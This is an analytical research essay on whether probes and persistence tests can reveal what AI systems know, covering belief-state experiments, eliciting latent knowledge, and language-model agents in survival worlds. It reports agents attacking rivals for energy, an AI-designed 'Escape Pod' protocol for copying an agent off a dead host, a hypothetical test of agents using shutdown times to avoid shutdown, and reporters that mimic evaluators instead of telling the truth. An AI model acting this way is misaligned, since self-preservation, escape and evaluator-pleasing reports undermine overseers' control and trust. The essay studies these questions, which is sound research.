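Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and prints a symbol at each step. Theirs had three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step the process has a 90 percent chance of staying where it is and a 5 percent chance of moving to each of the other states. It then prints the letter of its new state 85 percent of the time and each of the other letters 7.5 percent of the time. An observer who sees only the letters has to infer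 the state. After the letters A, A and B, for instance, the correct probabilities for the three states are about 54, 42 and 4 percent. Each such belief is a point in a triangle, and plotting all the beliefs that can arise gives an intricate fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next letter. During training it saw only letters, never hidden states or beliefs. They then took the 64 numbers in its final residual stream, the running record that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. With ordinary linear regression, they looked for a readout of the form

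belief ≈ W × activations + c

where W is a fixed table of weights and c a fixed offset. The readout reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

Like the ideal recorder, a transformer has access to every earlier letter in its context, so some map from its activations to the correct beliefs may exist even if it has learned nothing. The restriction to a linear map matters because such a map has only 195 adjustable numbers here, too few to store the answers for all 88,572 possible sequences of one to ten letters.

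Shai and colleagues also ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's architecture alone. A readout fitted to 20 percent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best readout sent every point to the centre of the triangle. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) explains that shuffling is needed in addition to held-out data because success on new inputs shows that a readout generalizes, but not that it would have failed with an arbitrary target.

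In the three-letter process, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief, so the readout might be finding only the network's prediction. To test this, Shai and colleagues trained another network on a process that prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The first bit does not affect the probabilities for the second, but an observer has to remember it to predict the third. Distances between the beliefs read from this network matched distances between the correct beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore encodes distinctions between beliefs even when they do not affect the next-bit prediction. However, no single layer contained the whole belief, and the readout worked only on all the layers together.

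Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. So failing to find a linear readout would not show that a network lacks the information. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later studied how attention, which combines information from different positions, builds up the belief geometry.

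### Larger models and several agents

Findings from small networks trained on a single artificial process may not apply to ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six off-the-shelf language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear readouts recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

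These figures are less impressive than they look, because sequences with no hidden structure, or in which each letter depended only on the previous one, also gave surprisingly high values in most families of processes. The gap between the real sequences and these simplified ones is more informative, and it tended to be larger where the theory predicted it would be, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.86. In two families, activations also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did. These results are good evidence that the models track more than short-range patterns and their next prediction, though the gap was missing for some processes.

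The fit is weaker for text that is closer to prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text that depended on a hidden variable with eight possible values. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The readout's most probable value was correct 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ideal observer.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) concerns networks that encode each hidden part of a process separately. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to agents that respond to each other. With two agents, linear readouts recovered the beliefs about each with an R² of at least 0.992. For five agents playing a version of the game of telephone, a general joint belief would take 59,048 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take 40. The variation in the networks' activations closely matched the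 separate beliefs.

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process can be described as agents in feedback, but they leave open which description a network uses when several would work. We therefore can't conclude that the network has discovered how many agents there are. The same problem arose with the counting machine, but here the network's activations provide evidence about which description it uses.

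### Whether the network uses what the readout finds

A linear readout shows that information is available in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates. To test this, researchers have to change the encoded belief and observe the effect.

Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The network's next prediction then moved about 98 percent of the way to what the new belief implied, but the method did not work for every process they tried. Balcells and colleagues made similar changes in language models. When they made the changes in the last third of the layers, the altered models' predictions fitted the inserted belief about as well as the unaltered models' predictions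 fitted the true one. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

These experiments show that the encoded belief affects the next prediction. But the belief contains that prediction as one component, and changing this component alone might be enough to produce the effect. Balcells and colleagues therefore also changed beliefs in directions that leave the next-letter probabilities the same. They could still detect the changes in later layers, but it remains unresolved whether the changes affect predictions about later letters.

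Other work gives reasons for caution. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studied a model trained to imitate an ideal assistant that learns a user's flight preferences. Errors in the beliefs read from the model did not significantly predict errors in its choices, though the paper warns against concluding that the beliefs do not matter. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that some interventions succeed by pushing activations tens of times further than they move naturally. Such an intervention can change the output without restoring the state the model would normally use.

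The same paper reports the most direct test of updating. In simple tasks that required a model to track a changing state, the experimenters overwrote the stored value and then let the model process the next move. The result depended on both the inserted value and the move, as the rules of the task required. This experiment tests the consistency equation by checking that an old state and a new input together lead to the right new state. But the tasks spelled out the current state in the text, so the experiment does not show that language models update hidden probabilities in the same way.

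## Whether persistence tests can find what a trained AI system knows

The belief-state experiments depended on knowing the correct answers, which the researchers did because they generated the data themselves. Nobody has such answers for a model that understands a situation better than its supervisors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the resulting problem: a model may represent a fact internally but report something else. A test that identified knowledge by its role in a system's persistence would be useful because researchers could apply it without trusting what the model reports.

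### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The system relies on a predictor, which uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The system considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there.

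Christiano and colleagues argue that in such a case the predictor seems to know about the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted what a tampered camera would show. They want to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about situations simple enough that people are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers honestly about hard ones.

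To see how this could fail, suppose that the predictor and the human both use Bayesian networks, but with different variables. The predictor's network records what is at each position in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's network and converts its position into the human's variable. A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

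When the person would be right, the two reporters give the same answer. They therefore have the same loss (the error score that training reduces), so it isn't obvious which one training would produce. When a plan would fool the person, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that all is well. If people make mistakes even in the simple situations, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

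Christiano describes latent knowledge as "instrumentally useful for achieving a low loss" in a talk abstract that Gerlach posted under the title *Eliciting latent knowledge*. This suggests that a persistence test could detect it, since such tests are meant to detect information that is useful to a system. But applying one also requires a system that persists, and there are at least five candidates for that system.

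### What persists?

After training, a model is a file of frozen weights, which Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, calls a static snapshot. Its boundary is the storage system through which other programs read it. Its steady-state density puts all the probability on a single state, and a quantity that never varies cannot correlate with anything. We can therefore treat the file as carrying information about the world only by comparing it with other files. For example, if we trained one model on the records of a factory in Leeds and another on those of a factory in Lyon, we could tell from the weights which factory each model came from. But if we swapped the two files, both would last just as long, because a disk preserves either file equally well. The disk and the people who look after it do all the maintenance, so the file scores no better than Flint's rock.

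A single forward pass is the computation that turns one input into one output. The input is its sensory state and the output is its active state, and together they form its boundary. If the computation is deterministic, the input fixes every internal value, so the internal values are trivially independent of the outside once we know the boundary. The pass is over in a moment and has no steady state of its own. We can define a distribution over its internal values, but that distribution depends on which inputs people send. The hardware completes the pass whether or not the values are accurate.

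Yet knowledge about a particular case has to be in the activations, because the vault predictor's weights are the same whether it is considering a plan that protects the diamond or one that loses it. The belief-state experiments also found beliefs in activations. Researchers therefore most need to look at activations, even though activations have the weakest claim to persistence of the candidates.

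A long-running agent with memory is a program that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the commands the model writes and saves notes for later calls. Its sensory states are incoming messages and the results of commands, its active states are outgoing commands, and its internal states are its notes. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) observes that an organism's self-maintenance generates its boundary, which the Markov blanket describes. Engineers usually set an agent's boundary by deciding which files and services the program can reach. The agent has no exact steady state because its notes accumulate, but its habits may be stable for weeks. Most agents rely on an operator for electricity and money, but one could in principle pay for its own server, restart failed processes and back up its notes, which makes this kind of agent the best candidate for a self-maintaining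 AI system.

During training, a model's weights change, and the training data are their sensory states. If the data are a fixed collection of text, there are no active states, since the weights can't affect which text comes next. Reinforcement learning does have active states, because the model's outputs influence what it learns from later. If engineers kept the size of the updates constant, the weights might settle into fluctuating around a region of low loss, which would be a kind of steady state, but engineers usually shrink the updates and then stop training. In any case, it is the training algorithm that pulls the weights back toward low loss.

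Patterns of weights inside the network do persist because of their effects, however. Those that lower the loss tend to survive further updates, while those that raise it tend to disappear. This resembles natural selection and is probably the closest match to Christiano's phrase. But this selection can't separate the translator from the simulator, because they have the same loss.

A trained model can be treated as a product, which a company offers for as long as that seems worthwhile and then retires. The boundary is the interface through which customers send requests and receive answers. The model itself may not change from one month to the next, so any steady state would have to belong to the whole series of versions, and the market would have to stay the same for long enough. The owners maintain the product, but unlike a file on a disk, it survives partly because of its answers, so the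 viability test is easy to apply.

### A model kept for agreeing

Suppose a machine is equally likely to be working or broken. An evaluator checks a gauge and forms a belief about the machine that is correct 90 percent of the time. An AI model has better sensors and access to the evaluator's notes, so its internal state encodes without error both the machine's true state and the evaluator's belief. When someone asks whether the machine is working, the model reports what the evaluator believes. The owners keep the model if its report matches the evaluator's belief.

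Let viability be the probability that the owners retain the model after one question. We can now scramble different parts of the model's information, keeping each of its internal states as common as before:

| What the model's state still depends on | Probability of being retained |
|---|---|
| The machine and the evaluator's belief | 1.00 |
| Only the evaluator's belief | 1.00 |
| Only the machine | 0.82 |
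| Neither | 0.50 |

In the third row, the model's record of the evaluator's belief still matches the machine 90 percent of the time, but its errors are now independent of the evaluator's. The report agrees with the evaluator when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The most important result is in the second row, where cutting the model's link to the truth does not reduce viability as long as the link to the evaluator remains. The model has 1.47 bits of information about the machine and the evaluator together, but only 1 bit is semantic. The other 0.47 bits are about when the evaluator is wrong, and by this test they have no semantic value for the model.

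Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of semantic content gives an even stranger result, because it can attribute to the model a mistake that the model has detected. Suppose the machine is broken, the evaluator thinks it is working, and the model's state encodes both facts. Under the optimal intervention, the semantic content of that state is that the evaluator thinks the machine is working and that there is a 90 percent chance the evaluator is right.

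Information that a model has never used can arguably still be knowledge. Suppose the owners put the same model in charge of ordering repairs the next day and told it to base its orders on the actual state of the machine. If it could do this at once, with no further training, it would be odd to say that it had only just learned to tell a broken machine from a working one. An auditor who had concluded from the viability test that the model didn't know the difference would have made a serious error.

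### Scoring success at a task

One possible fix is to measure viability by success at a task instead of by survival. Defining success as a true report doesn't help in this example, because the model repeats what the evaluator believes. Its reports are true 90 percent of the time, whether or not we scramble its remaining information about the machine. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that withholds information from one that lacks it.

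The result changes if the task draws on the model's record of the machine. When the model orders repairs from that record, it makes the right decision every time. If we scramble the record but preserve its link to the evaluator's belief, the model is right 82 percent of the time, so the information is now worth 0.18. The model's state is the same in the reporting task and the repair task, so the amount of knowledge we attribute to it depends on which goal we choose.

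Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tries to develop this approach by defining knowledge by its contribution to effective action. His example is a computer-driven go-kart that sees a right-hand turn ahead and plans how to take it. If the turn is swapped for a left-hand one at the last moment, the kart does worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand turn all along. Flint suggests that this loss of performance measures how much the kart had learned about the turn. A kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally well in both cases, even if it also records everything its sensors detect. The proposal therefore avoids the problem that recorders posed for mutual information as a measure of knowledge.

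But Flint rejects the proposal because knowledge seems able to accumulate without ever affecting an action. In his example, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. The model's record of the broken machine is similar. One commenter on Flint's essay, johnswentworth, suggests treating information as a limit on which actions an agent could choose. For example, a medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them the same way. This would give the right answer for the model, which could respond differently to working and broken machines. However, it tests what the model could do with its information and doesn't depend on whether the model persists.

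Measuring success also requires someone to know the truth. In a laboratory, researchers can break the machine themselves and check whether the model orders a repair. The people guarding the diamond have only the footage, and they need a reporter because they can't score every plan correctly themselves.

The vault's predictor is a more favourable case for a persistence test, because its developers keep it for predicting footage accurately. If we scrambled its information about camera tampering, its predictions would get worse whenever tampering changed what the camera showed, so the test would rightly count that information as meaningful. But a thief might leave a fake that looks exactly like the diamond. If the footage is the same either way, information about which stone is on the pedestal doesn't improve the predictions, so the test would miss it even if the predictor had it.

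A persistence test also doesn't help choose between a reporter that translates the model's record of the machine and one that simulates the evaluator. On questions that people have labeled correctly, the two succeed equally often, so a process that keeps successful reporters keeps both. Where people make mistakes, the simulator does better. In the factory, the translator would agree with the evaluator 90 percent of the time and the simulator would agree every time, so owners who kept the reporter that agreed more often would discard the one that reports what the model has recorded.

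*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes that a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system that merely memorizes its data has none. A model of the machine could meet this standard if, for example, it also predicted how the machine would vibrate after a repair. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, since they may understand language without understanding the world it describes. The criterion at least concerns understanding rather than survival, but applying it would still require a way to find the internal model.

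### The dispute over self-maintenance

Some researchers think the lack of self-maintenance is a deep limitation of current AI. *Generating meaning*, by Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, compares language models with living organisms, which it describes as active inference systems. Both have generative models, but an organism's model has to control the interactions that keep it alive. Language models learn passively from what others have written, whereas organisms constantly test their models by intervening in the world, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential for genuine understanding.

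Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, add that organisms "learn while they survive" and that their models include what is good or bad for them. But they acknowledge that a large and varied enough dataset might make agency unnecessary for learning, because every relevant contingency could be in the data. If a passive learner can end up with the same internal model as an active one, self-maintenance is one way to acquire knowledge but can't be part of what knowledge is.

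Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, think the contrast with organisms is mostly a matter of degree. They treat a language model's outputs as the active states of a Markov blanket. People publish the model's text on the web, carry out its plans and feed its output to other software. Some of the effects later appear in new models' training text. This closes the loop from action to perception, but in 2023 the loop was very slow because a new generation of models appeared only about once a year.

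Kulveit and colleagues predicted that the loop could close in three ways, each faster than the last:

1. Developers train the next model on web text that includes the previous model's outputs.
2. They use conversations with a model to fine-tune later versions of it.
3. They update a model continuously from its outputs and users' responses.

"Predictive Minds: LLMs As Atypical Active Inference Agents" suggests that a tighter loop between acting and sensing the results would make language models more aware of themselves and lead them to change the world to match their predictions. This is a serious possibility, and it answers the objection that language models can't act. But a thermostat also acts and senses the results, yet it does nothing to keep itself in existence. Similarly, a model could make the web more predictable without affecting whether its developers train a successor.

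Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, takes the opposite view and places conversational language models at S0, along with thermostats, on a scale of organization that runs from S0 to S4. Bacteria are at S1 because they maintain their own boundaries and their actions affect whether they survive. A language model's boundaries depend on infrastructure, its goals come from outside, and its outputs "have no consequences for its own persistence".

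That last claim fits a file of weights but is too strong for a product, since a company may retire a model whose answers disappoint its customers. More accurately, a model's outputs affect its persistence only through people's decisions. Macrine leaves open whether agents with memory and tools could reach S1, but grants that language models solve problems using representations even though they lack biological self-maintenance. If so, a system can represent things without maintaining itself, and we learn little about what it knows by classing it with thermostats.

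A related objection is that a language model cannot count as self-sustaining because it depends on machines and code that it did not make. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) replies that people often wrongly assume self-replication requires an entity to build itself from scratch. The reply seems fair, since animals also depend on oxygen and food that other organisms make. But an animal has to breathe and eat, whereas a stored model can do nothing for years and still work when someone loads it.

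*The Problem of Meaning* proposes that an artificial agent could have a norm of its own, namely to keep its expected free energy as low as possible, so that information would mean something to the agent itself and not only to its users. The paper also raises the objection that such an agent might only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that genuine autonomy might require a material body. Even if the proposal succeeds, it concerns whether things matter to an agent, which is a separate question from what the agent knows. The model in the factory, for example, could know that the machine was broken even if this didn't matter to it.

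### Language models in survival worlds

In several recent studies, language-model agents have a supply of energy and can die. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and landing on food provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. The prompt contains these rules but no instruction to survive.

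In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, while those using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83.3 percent. In another experiment, the experimenters told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o agents always complied when the path was safe, but only 33.3 percent of the time when it crossed lethal poison. Three of the eight models, including GPT-4.1, complied every time in both conditions.

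Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models survival-oriented habits. That is plausible, but their evidence for a survival instinct is weak. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3 to 16.7 percent, probably from five of six trials to one. In the poison experiment, agents that always complied got fewer than seven steps north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so an agent that held back may have judged that it would die before reaching the treasure.

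In the same study, single agents gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the coordinates of nearby food as when it showed the surroundings as a map made of text characters. If the two formats conveyed the same facts, the difference in energy came from how well the agents could use them. A viability test would therefore give a lower value to the information in the map, although a person could read the same food locations from either format.

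*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a viability test. Five agents, each using a different small language model, used energy for every token they generated. Each call used 0.015 × (number of tokens) × √(model size in billions of parameters) units, so generating 10,000 tokens used about 300 units for a 4-billion-parameter model and about 450 for a 9-billion-parameter one. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units for correctly answering easy, medium or hard exam questions. An agent that ran out of energy was deactivated until another agent donated some. Each run lasted up to 30 rounds, with five runs per condition.

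Agents normally saw a record of recent rounds, including their own successes and failures. In one variant, Hansen and colleagues removed all of this history. The table gives the average number of rounds for which each agent stayed active:

| Agent's model | Competitive, with memory | Competitive, no memory | Cooperative, with memory | Cooperative, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
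| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 15.2 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 15.4 |
| Average | 21.8 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 23.1 |

On average, agents lasted slightly longer without memory, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't establish that memory does harm. Memory clearly affected behaviour, though. In the competitive setting, hard questions made up 38 percent of those agents attempted with memory and 57 percent without it. Hansen and colleagues infer that agents use their records to judge risk. If they are right, the agents had information about their own abilities and acted on it sensibly, yet a viability test based on how long they lasted would give that information no positive value.

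One explanation is that memory also increased spending. In the competitive setting, the largest model spent 451 units a round with memory and 325 without. Removing a memory also differs from scrambling it. Giving each agent the history of an agent from another run would be closer to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, and might harm the agent more by misleading it about what it can do.

In the cooperative setting, Hansen and colleagues told agents to maximize the group's total energy. The Gemma agent used 29 percent of its actions to donate, mostly to the two larger models, which kept running out of energy. Its average survival dropped from 30 rounds to 23.8. To donate usefully, it had to know which agents had been deactivated. If that knowledge led it to give away energy it needed, the knowledge had a negative value for its own survival, as information about an intruder can have for a honeybee.

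All these worlds are simulations, and the researchers define what counts as death in them. *TerraLingua* (2026), for instance, explicitly informs each agent of its remaining energy and lifetime. When an agent dies in one of these worlds, a program stops calling the model for it, and the model's weights don't change.

### Trying to earn a living

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment to the real internet. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks, with persistent memory, online accounts and a budget that paid for their model calls. Running out of money counted as death. The agents were supposed to earn enough to keep running, but none did before the initial $600 ran out. The researchers then gave them $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had written, which was the first income any of them had earned on its own.

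The agents became more active without prompting, but Masumori and colleagues had changed their instructions. The original prompt described each agent as a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers replaced this with a description of the agent as artificial life. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the new description from behaviour that emerged by itself.

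They observe that a language model can competently solve a problem it is given and still be much worse at finding and solving the problems that would keep it going. Agents also have difficulty earning money online because many sites require a phone number or a test that the user is human. The agents' failure to support themselves is therefore poor evidence about what they knew. Once they had an allowance, much of what they knew could not affect their survival, as with the bird whose keeper feeds it.

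Before the allowance, some of the agents' information probably did matter. Early on, one agent woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking up only to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let agents set it. An agent that knows what each waking costs can then make its money last longer. *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes systems that merely maintain themselves from those that can also switch between ways of interacting as conditions change. A candle flame melts the wax it needs but can't do anything different when the wax runs low. An agent that wakes less often when its balance falls has a simple version of this ability to switch, even if someone else provides the money.

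### What a persistence test could still show

For agents that really have to secure their own resources, the viability test would answer the narrower question of which information helps them keep running. The test is easier to carry out on software than on birds, because researchers can copy an agent many times, exchange notes between some of the copies, and run them all from the same starting point. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes a design that would suit this test. It represents an agent's language, actions, bodily state and personal history separately, so that an experimenter can fix or remove the connections between them.

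Suppose the agents' notes include the time at which their overseers plan to shut down a server. In a closed test environment, the researchers could shuffle these times among half of the copies. If copies with accurate times stayed running more often, then the agents' information about their overseers was helping them avoid shutdown, whatever they reported about their aims. Safety researchers would want to know this, but they would still have to find out how the information helped, since an agent might move to another server just to finish a job.

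A negative result would mean much less. The agents might know the shutdown time and accept it, or have no way to act on it. They might also know a lot about subjects unrelated to staying online. The test can therefore give evidence that an agent has and uses certain information, but it can't show that an agent lacks information or is withholding it. The test is also harder to apply to facts stored in the weights, because researchers would have to find those facts before they could scramble them.

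Selecting AI systems for survival would not make them honest either. Zare proposes replacing training on human feedback with an artificial ecology in which small programs compete for energy, and argues that flattery could not arise because no human evaluator would reward it. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiment to support it. Removing the evaluator would remove one reason to flatter people, but competition for energy can reward other kinds of deception. For example, harmless hoverflies evolved to look like wasps without any human rewarding the resemblance.

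Researchers would also have to decide what counts as the same agent. The OpenLife agents designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, which allows an encrypted copy of an agent to move elsewhere once the group confirms that the agent's host machine has died. If an agent used this protocol, its original process would have ended, its notes would survive in the copy, and the model's weights would have been safe throughout. Information about where to send the copy would be vital to preserving the notes but would make no difference to whether the process or the weights survived.
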